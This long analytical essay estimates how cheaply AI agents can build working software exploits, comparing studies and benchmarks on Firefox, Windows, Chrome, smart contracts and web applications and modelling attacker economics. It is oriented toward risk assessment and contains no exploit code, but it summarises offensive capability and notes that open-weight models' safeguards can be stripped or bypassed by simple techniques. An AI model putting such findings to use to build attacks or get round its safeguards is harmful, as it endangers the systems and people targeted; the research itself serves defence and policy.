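# When autonomous exploitation becomes cheap enough for ordinary attackers

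## What would count as cheap enough for an ordinary attacker?

Autonomous exploitation means that an AI agent builds and uses an exploit (a program or input that breaks into a computer system) while a person at most chooses the goal. Until recently, a small number of skilled people did this work, and they might spend weeks on a single flaw. Attempts to automate it go back at least to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for automated hacking systems, but large language models sped up progress. In June 2025, an AI system from the company XBOW topped the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where researchers report software flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 reports in a few months. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron published on Schneier on Security, recounts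 that history and argues that AI can make rare expertise widely available to average criminals.

A year later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that a model anyone can download had built attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Whether $1,000 is cheap depends on who is paying, what they are attacking and how much they can hope to earn.

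### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another person's files. An exploit uses the flaw to gain access or control, and developing one can take most of the effort. A common halfway point is making the software crash on demand, which proves that the attacker has located the flaw and knows what triggers it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 18 recently fixed flaws in Firefox. The model produced a crash for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8.

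Browsers, phones and operating systems have several layers of defence, so one exploit may get an attacker past only one of them. An exploit chain combines several exploits to get past successive layers. Chaining most concerned Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could both make the parts of a chain and join them into complete attacks.

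How long a flaw stays useful to an attacker depends on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix yet exists, usually because the software's maker does not know of it. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has disclosed or fixed, but that remains on systems whose owners have not updated them. A fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old version of the software with the new one, but for years that comparison was slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix, and that 16 of the 25 n-days in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. For the Firefox fixes in their own study, the median patch gap (the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users) was 19 days. An attacker who needs a month would usually be too late, but Mythos Preview finished its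 first exploit in under an hour.

A reliable exploit is only one step of an intrusion. The attacker also has to find systems that run the vulnerable software, deliver the exploit, move from the first machine to others that hold something of value, avoid detection throughout, and turn access into money or damage. Some intruders never need an exploit. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how outsiders might steal AI companies' technical secrets. The experts rated using exposed passwords, taking advantage of misconfigured systems and deceiving staff as feasible even for the least capable attackers.

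An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and picking the next command. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and repeated attempts. For attacks on Windows, Xiao and colleagues used a deliberately simple harness. It gave the agent a test machine running the vulnerable version, a command line, a text editor and a few scripts that reported whether the machine had crashed. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents built on two commercial models target a zero-day in a JavaScript interpreter, and the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits for it.

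Models read and write text as tokens, which are word fragments that average about four for every three words. Developers charge by the token, so failed attempts cost money too. The useful measure is therefore the cost per working exploit, which is the total spending on attempts, including failures, divided by the number of exploits that work. Setup is a separate, one-time cost that covers the harness, the test environment and the trials needed before exploits become cheap to produce.

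Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can remove the safety controls from one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no effective way to update a model's safeguards once its weights are released.

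### Who the ordinary attacker is

From here on, "ordinary attacker" means a person or small group with at most about $10,000, no specialist exploit skill and access only to publicly available models. They can install software, follow instructions and describe a goal to an agent, but cannot work out why an exploit failed. They can use commercial models available to anyone with a credit card, though the models' safeguards may hinder them. They cannot use restricted models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

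The closest published benchmark is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND that sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", or OC. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and scored how feasible various kinds of attack were for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only commonplace security.

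| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Flaw with a fix available | Single zero-day | Zero-days at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 4 | 4 | 2 |
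| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary attacker doesn't fit any of RAND's tiers, having the budget of OC2 but less skill than even OC1, whose members have "some limited professional expertise". Each tier in RAND's scale has all the capacities of the tiers below it, so money, skill and time rise together. That was a fair simplification in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the tiers unchanged two years later. A capable agent makes it less accurate, because the model provides the skill and the attacker needs only money. In RAND's terms, the question is when $10,000 and a public model will let an amateur do what the experts scored at 1 for amateurs and 4 for crime syndicates.

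The scores are approximate. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than averages, and the tiers as points along a continuum. The scores also describe feasibility in 2024. Still, the experts agreed most on the part of the table that matters here, since their opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks and they agreed more about the weaker tiers than about states.

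RAND warns that an estimate of, say, half a million dollars for an attack usually covers developing it from scratch, whereas an organisation that already has tools and staff pays only the extra cost of one more use. An ordinary attacker starts without either. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on research and preliminary testing before their attacks on Firefox came down to $1,000 each, and no ordinary attacker could have paid for that first stage. If somebody publishes a working harness, though, later attackers get that stage for free. Setup therefore counts against the $10,000 unless a ready-made version is freely available.

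### Five targets

Software varies so much in how well its makers defend it that a single date for "cheap hacking" would mean very little. Five targets cover most of the range:

1. A disclosed flaw in server software that is exposed to the internet: the attacker builds an exploit for an n-day and uses it on servers that still have the flaw.
2. A browser attack built from a fix that has not yet reached users.
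3. A new flaw in widely used software, together with a working exploit for it.
4. An intrusion that runs from first entry to control of a whole network.
5. Silent compromise of an up-to-date phone, whose owner has installed every update, taps nothing and notices nothing.

Exploiting a target becomes cheap enough on the first date when an ordinary attacker could succeed for $10,000 or less, including the cost of failed attempts. A demonstration by experts with a restricted model does not meet this test, though it is often an early sign of what will meet it later.

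Exposed servers are the easiest place to start, and amateurs were attacking them before AI agents were. RAND's experts already gave OC1 a middling 3 for flaws with a fix available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) mentions the many free exploit frameworks available to attackers. An agent lets amateurs also exploit flaws for which nobody has yet published a ready-made attack.

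Exploiting a browser flaw whose fix has not yet reached users is harder, because a browser has several layers of defence and the attacker must finish before the update arrives. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, compromised all six Firefox releases on which Ament and colleagues tried it, but failed against Google's Chrome after a similar outlay of around $100,000. A new flaw has no fix to show the attacker where to look. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Finding such flaws is half of the third target, and ordinary attackers cannot use the model.

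Taking control of a whole network is a different sort of problem, because the agent has to string together many steps without losing track, even if each step is simple. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models both on narrow tasks and on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that take many steps to cross. In its 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on the narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on the ranges. The list is only a rough order of difficulty. Agents may well be able to take over a careless small firm's network before they can find and exploit a new flaw in a leading browser. Phones are the clearest example of a hard target, because vendors spend the most on protecting the systems with the most users, and an attack that needs no action from the owner can't rely on the owner's mistakes, which are the usual weak point.

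### When an attack pays

An attacker who can afford an attack may still not profit from it. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research spent years studying why only a small fraction of people come to harm online each year, even though billions neglect basic precautions. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he argues that criminals who want money have limited gains and real costs, and must make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs, however, costs far more than the information is worth.

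The condition for an attack to break even is

N·p·v > F + N·c + R

where N is the number of targets, p the chance of success against each, v what the attacker gains from a success, F the cost of the exploit, c the cost of working on each target, and R the expected cost of being caught. The left side is expected income and the right side is expected spending. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simpler version, in which an attack is worth the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Their version folds the work on each victim into the profit. Separating it out as c makes a good deal of difference, as an invented case shows.

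Suppose an attacker has 500 targets, a 20% chance of success against each, and no fear of being caught, so that R is zero. There will be about 100 successes, and they must pay for everything, including the 400 failures. Dividing the right side of the condition by 100 gives the amount that each success must earn:

| | Work on each target costs $50 | Work on each target costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit costs $26,000 | $510 | $270 |
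| Exploit costs $1,000 | $260 | $20 |

In the left-hand column, the exploit becomes 26 times cheaper, but the required income falls by only about half. Rewriting the condition as v > (F + R)/(N·p) + c/p shows why. The first term spreads the cost of the exploit over all the successes, so it falls from $260 per success to $10. The second term doesn't depend on the exploit. At a 20% success rate, each success has to cover the cost of work on five targets, which at $50 each is $250, even if exploits are free. The required income falls to $20 only when both costs fall.

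If a success is worth $200 and the average target brings in $40 but costs $50 to work on, the attacker loses an average of $10 on each additional target, and even a free exploit would not make the attack profitable. If the work costs only $2 per target, the attacker gains an average of $38 on each and recovers the cost of a $1,000 exploit by the 27th target.

Cheaper exploits matter a great deal on their own when there are few targets, as with obscure software. If an attacker spends $50 of work on each of ten targets instead of 500, and two attacks succeed, each success must bring in $13,250 to break even on a $26,000 exploit, but $750 on a $1,000 exploit. Carlini and colleagues observe that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. A fall in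 F alone makes less popular software worth attacking, provided that each victim is worth several hundred dollars.

A low success rate also matters less when work on each target is cheap. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents can be profitable even if they rarely succeed, because attackers can afford to fail repeatedly. If an exploit costs $1,000 and is tried on 500 targets with a 1% success rate, each success must earn $400 to break even when the work costs $2 per target, and $5,200 when it costs $50. Their claim therefore holds at $2 per target but not at $50, unless the victims are among the few worth $5,200 or more to the attacker.

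Setting R to zero understates the attacker's costs. Suppose the attacker faces a 5% chance of a punishment they would pay $200,000 to avoid. R is then $10,000, which adds $100 to what each of the 100 successes must earn. That raises the required earnings per success from $510 to $610, or from $20 to $120 in the cheaper case. As the technical work gets cheaper, the risk of arrest makes up a larger share of the total cost, and better exploit-building does little to reduce that risk. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a game-theory paper on mobile networks, similarly subtracts both a fixed development cost and an expected cost of attribution or response from the attacker's payoff. In its model, defences that lower the return on known routes drive out marginal attackers but give a highly capable attacker more reason to look for a new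 route.

An ordinary attacker also has at most $10,000 to spend. The totals for the table's four cells are $51,000, $27,000, $26,000 and $2,000, so only the last is within budget. Someone with a $1,000 exploit and $50 of work per target could still start with 180 targets and use the proceeds to attack more, or do the work personally and not count the hours. People who attack out of curiosity, spite or politics don't need to break even. They only need to stay within the budget, and using a cheap exploit on a handful of targets costs well under $10,000.

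### Why scarce attackers have protected small targets

Most organisations are safe partly because attacking them would cost more than it would earn. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the offensive abilities of AI models, calls the underlying assumption "attacker scarcity", meaning that serious intrusions need rare expertise, which limits how many targets anyone can pursue at once. In its example, a software company with 50 employees runs little risk of a targeted, expert intrusion because the people capable of one have more valuable things to attack. Irregular argues that if AI makes the expert steps cheap, attackers could target small organisations too, and could attack more of a large organisation's systems at the same time. An agent wouldn't need to be fully autonomous to lower the cost, because it could speed up the steps where attackers used to get stuck while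 a person directs it.

The argument is sound, but it concerns c at least as much as F, and Irregular gives no figure for either. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which Herley presented in 2010, explains why the distinction matters. It separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. Rewards from a scalable attack grow in proportion to its reach, while costs grow more slowly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling his audience that in that case "you attack everyone as often as possible." A cheap exploit does not by itself turn a targeted attack into a scalable one, because somebody still has to look around inside each network, decide what is worth taking and negotiate with the victim.

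The people who carry out an attack are expensive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that $100,000 a month could cover a ten-person ransomware team, compared with hardware and software costs in the single-digit thousands. Early signs suggest that models can do some of the same work for very little money. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had language models search about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, for passwords and other valuable secrets. The search cost roughly $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, but that covers only reading the emails, not breaking in to get them or collecting money afterwards.

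## What does a working exploit cost when an AI builds it?

Published prices for AI-built exploits range from about $3 to about $2,000, partly because some targets are much harder than others and partly because the people who publish the prices measure different things. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* also gives a price of $1,738 in the body of the article. Both figures are correct and come from a test that Anthropic published in December 2025.

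### Attempts, exploits and victims

Anthropic's test used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Its benchmark, SCONE-bench, scores a model by how much money it can steal in simulation. To estimate the cost of a real attack, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts for new flaws, and the model fees came to about $3,476.

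The cost per attempt was therefore $3,476 ÷ 2,849, or $1.22. But GPT-5 found only two new flaws that it could exploit, about one per 1,400 attempts, so the cost per working exploit was $3,476 ÷ 2, or $1,738. If an attempt costs a and works with probability s, a working exploit costs a/s on average, so a low success rate can make exploits expensive even when each attempt costs little.

Headlines often leave out the one-time setup cost and the cost per victim. The cost per victim is the attacker's total spending, including the work on every target, divided by the number of successful break-ins.

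Smart contracts are a special case because the exploit itself takes the money. The thief has no network to explore and nobody to negotiate with, so the cost per victim is close to the cost of the exploit, and profit is easy to calculate. According to CryptoSlate, the two exploits would have brought in $3,694, for a profit of about $109 each.

The 6% profit on spending was thin and depended on luck. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when Anthropic tested it, and the other about $1,200, which is less than the average cost of finding one. If GPT-5 had missed either flaw, the search would have lost money. At the same odds, about one in seven searches of this size would find nothing. But the more valuable flaw would have earned nearly $19,000 when its contract held the most money, and a real thief wouldn't search every contract. Skipping half of them without missing either flaw would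 cut the cost per exploit to $869.

Anthropic updated the benchmark in 2026 with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 when given eight tries at each, for a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This result measures ability more than cost, because all 12 contracts had a flaw worth exploiting, whereas GPT-5 had to search more than 1,400 contracts for each flaw it found.

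### Firefox for $1,000, after $100,000

Setup cost matters most in Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before it ships them and describes them as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. Epoch first told the model to look for fixes that the release didn't yet include. The model then worked alone, picking out the changes that mattered for security and deciding which flaws to use and how to combine them.

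The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases from 156.0 to 158.0.1, covering every version current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12.

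The $1,000 in model fees for each attack covered a good deal of trial and error, according to Ament and colleagues. In one attempt the model found a memory flaw and used it to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other defences kept it from reaching the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added more stages until the page worked.

Epoch spent a total of $100,000 or more on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings. That comes to about $17,000 for each of the six releases. If setup costs S and each of n exploits costs a further m, the average cost per exploit is S/n + m. Firefox now ships an update every week, so an attacker who kept going for a year would bring the average down to about $2,800. Somebody repeating the work would probably pay less than Epoch did, because they would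 know in advance that it can succeed, but how much less is a guess. These figures leave out the researchers' own time, which an attacker without their skills couldn't replace just by working longer.

The $1,000 price may not have lasted, either. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second, unpublished flaw, which Cornelißen notes the model found again in every attempt. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Epoch expects the fix to make further attacks considerably harder, so $1,000 is best read as the price of attacking Firefox while that flaw was open. GLM-5.3 might find another such flaw as easily, or it might need much longer.

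Safeguards did not add to the cost. Epoch presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider of the model, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in simulated tests for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

Epoch spent roughly $100,000 trying to exploit Chrome and failed, so there is no cost per working exploit to report, but the failure suggests a rough lower limit. If exploits turned up at random at an average cost of $33,000 each, spending $100,000 would produce none only about 5% of the time. The true average with this model and setup was therefore probably above $33,000. But some of the money must have gone on learning how to approach Chrome, and Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight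 model might succeed.

In September 2026, Le Fil IA, a French AI news site, reported a much lower price for Chrome. It said Anthropic had found that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on the browser for $20.40. The item is a machine-written summary of another outlet's article, so it is weak evidence. Even if the figure is right, an "attack on Chrome" could mean exploiting one known flaw in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine, or compromising an up-to-date browser using only public fixes, as Epoch attempted. The prices of those two attacks could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

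### Windows for $2,000, with a restricted model

Anthropic's June 2026 study of n-days covered Windows as well as Firefox. Xiao and colleagues took 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had fixed in January and February. Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to compare the old and new versions of the compiled program. The aim was to go from an account with few rights to full control of the machine.

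Mythos Preview made Windows crash with 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total, or $122 per crash. It turned 8 of the flaws into complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. A complete exploit cost 16 times as much as a crash, so the model would have looked far more dangerous for the money if judged only by crashes. If the $15,700 covers all 63 runs (three per flaw), each attempt cost about $250.

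These exploits give more control over a machine to an attacker who can already run programs on it, but the attacker has to get that access some other way. An exploit like Epoch's, which starts when the target visits a web page, is more useful to a remote attacker and costs half as much.

For Firefox, the study reports times instead of costs. Mythos Preview produced its 8 exploits in roughly 12 hours, with a limit of three million tokens per run. Xiao and colleagues tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and counted an exploit as working if it read a secret file the engine should not be able to reach. Attackers often enter a browser through this engine, but the complete browser has further defences. Epoch's six successes were against the complete browser, so the two sets of results are not interchangeable.

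Anthropic's publicly released models did much worse, even though the researchers had turned their safeguards off. Opus 4.8, the best of them, wasn't far behind Mythos Preview at causing crashes, which it did with 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 15 of the 21 Windows flaws. But it built only two working Firefox exploits, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each and the other public models built none. No public model completed a Windows exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close in several runs.

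Xiao and colleagues conclude that an n-day attacker now mainly needs a few thousand dollars and access to a model. In June 2026, this was true for Windows only if the attacker had access to Mythos Preview. This evidence suggests that an ordinary attacker who spent $15,700 on Opus 4.8 would have produced only crashes.

### What two benchmarks add

Studies of single products cover a few dozen flaws at most. Two benchmarks published in 2026 test exploit-building more systematically, and one provides enough cost data to compare models.

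ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, consists of 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. According to Cheng and colleagues, the benchmark divides the job into 16 abilities in five tiers. The lowest tiers cover reaching and triggering the flaw, and the highest tier is running any code the attacker chooses within V8. A program checks each ability. For the higher tiers, it repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so that a lucky guess doesn't pass.

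Partial scores show where models get stuck. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the V8 sandbox, a defence that keeps a flaw in the engine from affecting the rest of the program. It reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other system to reach that tier did so on two flaws, using a proprietary harness. Reliability also matters because an attacker may get only one try at a real target. Publicly known exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that worked almost every time.

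*ExploitGym* (2026) is larger and more varied, with 898 fixed flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Later results use 869 of them. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run code that the system should not allow and use it to fetch a secret string created for that run. A judge model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The standard settings allow two hours and switch off defences such as the V8 sandbox. The agent therefore starts with a crash, which is about where many of Xiao and colleagues' runs ended, and may face weaker defences than a real attacker would. Exploits should therefore cost less on this benchmark than in real attacks.

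The best cost data come from *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness designed to help open-weight models with long exploits. The paper tests GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the harness and compares them with published results for closed models. The table gives the average cost per task, successful or not, and the implied cost per working exploit.

| Model | Tasks run | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per working exploit |
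|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, specialised harness | 225 | $4.80 | 79 | $14 to $53 |
| GLM-5.3, specialised harness | 485 | $20.91 | 157 | $65 to $116 |
| GPT-5.5, general coding harness | 869 | $35.43 | 129 | $239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general coding harness | 869 | $147 | 293 | $436 |

The GLM models have a range of costs per success because they attempted only the tasks that security experts on the team selected from the benchmark. For GLM-5.3, dividing the money spent by the number of successes gives $20.91 × 485 ÷ 157, or about $65. If the experts picked the more promising tasks, that is too low for the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore count every task they didn't run as a failure, at the same average cost, which gives $20.91 × 869 ÷ 157, or about $116. That looks pessimistic, since some of those tasks would surely have succeeded. But the true figure could be even higher if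 the remaining tasks were harder and cost more than $20.91 each. An agent that fails may carry on until time runs out, while one that succeeds can stop early.

Either way, exploits produced by GLM-5.3 in this harness cost at most half as much as those produced by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran in a general-purpose harness, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model. Wang and colleagues also gave their agents eight hours per task, compared with six for the published results. They argue that cost is a fairer basis for comparison than time because models run at different speeds.

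Price per attempt can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.82 per task, almost exactly the same as GLM-5.2, but it solved only about 12 tasks. Each exploit therefore cost roughly $350, between 6 and 25 times as much as with GLM-5.2.

The rule that an exploit must use the intended flaw makes exploits look more expensive than they would be for an attacker. GLM-5.3 fetched the secret string in 197 tasks, but in 40 of them it used a different flaw, and the benchmark counts those as failures even though the exploits worked. Counting all 197 successes lowers the cost per exploit from $65 to $51. All 40 were in ordinary programs, which have more flaws to stumble on than V8 or the kernel.

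GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks than any other model here, at the highest price per exploit. It cost about $97,000 more to run than GPT-5.5 and solved 164 more tasks, or about $590 for each additional task. That is well above either model's average, which would make sense if the extra tasks were harder. The average price on a mixed benchmark mostly reflects flaws that several models can already exploit, and it is a poor guide to what the next exploit would cost an attacker.

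### Could an exploit really cost $3?

The lowest cost figures come from companies with something to sell. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release, reports that the company's agents built working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 disclosed flaws, with a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. On the same day, Quantro released two tools, one that rates how easily an AI could exploit a given flaw and one that scans an organisation's systems for such flaws. Both are free, but Quantro's business is automating security work for companies, so it benefits if they fear cheap exploits.

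The figure is still worth taking seriously, and the checks behind it were better than such announcements usually have. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), an article about the study, describes them. Before each test, the system specified a sign that would show the exploit had worked. It then tried the exploit on the vulnerable program and on the fixed version, and gave the vulnerable program a harmless input. The exploit counted only if the sign appeared in the first case and not in the other two. Another company, Loginsoft, checked the method and 998 of the results, but it had also supplied data for the study, so it wasn't fully independent.

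How useful a reported exploit is to an attacker depends on what the system accepts as proof that it worked. Running commands on a server is far more useful than crashing it, and a system that accepts either as proof will report many cheap exploits. The press release calls the results "proof-of-concept" exploits, a term that, as Cheng and colleagues point out, people often use for code that only shows a flaw is reachable.

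The choice of flaws matters even more. Quantro's sample consisted largely of open-source software that runs in a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs. Such software is easy to test, but the sample leaves out most of the expensive targets, such as phones and the Windows kernel. All the flaws were already public, so the agents didn't have to discover any.

The median also doesn't reflect how much the most expensive cases cost or what was spent on the 846 failures. Suppose the average successful exploit also cost $2.83. The price per working exploit would then be $3.93 if each failure cost the same, or $13.80 if each failure cost ten times as much. The price stays low in both cases because almost three-quarters of the attempts worked. The low price comes from the kind of software in the sample and what counted as proof, much more than from leaving out these costs.

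Quantro emphasizes that 89% of the flaws its agents exploited are missing from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It concludes that defenders are neglecting flaws that AI can exploit for next to nothing. But many of these flaws may be missing because they are in programs few people use, or because they give an intruder nothing worth having. If so, cheap exploits would make only some of them worth attacking.

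*Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) reports a similar cost for exploiting websites. The authors' company, LaunchSafe, sells automated security testing, and its agent solved all 104 tasks in a public set of practice web applications for $478.99 in model fees. To solve each task, the agent had to retrieve a random string that hadn't existed before the test. Because it solved every task, the average of $4.61 is both the cost per target and the cost per working exploit.

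Much of that success came from the setup. LaunchSafe built or improved about 50 of the agent's tools during the same campaign, using what it learned from failures, and then counted how many targets the agent could solve. The eight hardest applications took a median of only two steps each, fewer than the easy ones, because the agent had a purpose-built tool for them. Narisetty and Kore take this to mean that difficulty largely disappears once the right tool exists. The $4.61 is therefore the price of attacking familiar targets with finished tools. The company has withheld the tools, so another attacker would have to build their own, and an unfamiliar website would probably cost more.

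Despite these reservations, the low cost estimates are probably the right order of magnitude for disclosed flaws in ordinary server software. Amateurs were already attacking such software before AI agents could. Even if each exploit really cost $283, a hundred times Quantro's median, an ordinary attacker could afford dozens.

### Why prices differ so much

The main results differ in what the agent started with and in what it had to achieve.

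| Target | Starting point | Success | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly open-source software | A disclosed flaw | A sign chosen in advance | $2.83 (median) |
| Practice web applications | A web address | A hidden string | $4.61, after setup |
| Programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | An input that triggers the flaw | Forbidden code and a hidden string | $65 to $116 with GLM-5.3 |
| Current Firefox release | Public fixes | A file from the visitor's computer | $1,000, after setup |
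| Smart contracts | No known flaw | Simulated theft | $1,738 |
| Windows kernel | A fix without source code | Full control from a limited account | $2,000 with Mythos Preview |
| Current Chrome release | Public fixes | Comparable to Firefox | None for about $100,000 |

Layers of defence raise the cost of an exploit faster than one might expect. In a hypothetical attack where every stage must work, each try at a stage costs $20 and a quarter of tries succeed, so completing one stage costs $80 on average. The cost of completing several stages depends on whether the agent can keep its progress when a later stage fails.

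| Stages | Agent keeps its progress | Any failure means starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | $160 | $400 |
| 3 | $240 | $1,680 |
| 4 | $320 | $6,800 |

With k stages and a chance q of success at each try, the middle column is 20k/q and the right-hand column is 20(1/q^k − 1)/(1 − q). The middle column grows linearly with the number of stages, while the right-hand column roughly quadruples with each added stage. Real attacks fall between the two because an agent can save working code, but it may find that an early choice has made a later stage impossible, or lose track of what it has already tried.

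A good harness moves the cost towards the middle column. Wang and colleagues built one that divides the work into three stages, accepts progress only when a test confirms it, and keeps a shared record of results and dead ends. In a trial on 40 tasks, the complete harness solved 30. Without the division into stages, it solved 24 and the cost rose by 66%. Without the advice that security experts had written for each stage, it also solved 24, and the cost rose by 85%. When the agents could not try several routes at once, they solved only 18. An ordinary attacker using a bare model would pay these higher prices, or would have to find a harness that someone else had already built with the necessary expertise.

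The cost also depends heavily on what the AI is told about the flaw at the start. Wang and colleagues also ran GLM-5.2 in a simple harness on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious flaws in real web applications. It succeeded on 85% of them when it was given information about the flaw, and on 50% when it had to find the flaw itself. If each attempt costs the same, a working exploit is 1.7 times as expensive when the AI has to find the flaw. Every one of those applications had a serious flaw, whereas the contracts in the smart-contract search might have had none. Most of that search's $1,738 per exploit was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

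The attacker's freedom to choose what to exploit matters at least as much. When Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox fixes, it produced a crash in all 50 runs for seven of them, so an attacker who could use any Firefox flaw could have ignored the difficult ones. Opus 4.8 was that consistent on only one, but one may be all such an attacker needs. Someone who wants to break into a particular company has to exploit whatever software it runs, and could pay many times the average price.

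Exploitability ratings written with human attackers in mind poorly predict which flaws an AI can exploit cheaply. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and built a complete exploit for one of the flaws rated unlikely.

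## How fast is that cost falling?

AI-built exploits get cheaper if developers charge less for each token, if agents use fewer tokens per attempt, or if more attempts succeed:

cost per working exploit = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

The factors multiply, so halving the token price, halving the number of tokens needed and doubling the chance of success would cut the cost of an exploit to an eighth. Token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of an attack. If a model cost twice as much per token but needed a quarter of the tokens and succeeded twice as often, its exploits would cost a quarter as much.

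### Price, tokens and success

Developers rarely change the price of a model that is already on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that existing listings got only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. One exception is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI made much cheaper after the model had improved the software that runs it for customers, according to Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*.

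Buyers usually save more by switching to a newer model. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then tracked the price per token at a fixed level of capability. That price fell about 40% a year, although the data are consistent with anything from 10% to 59%.

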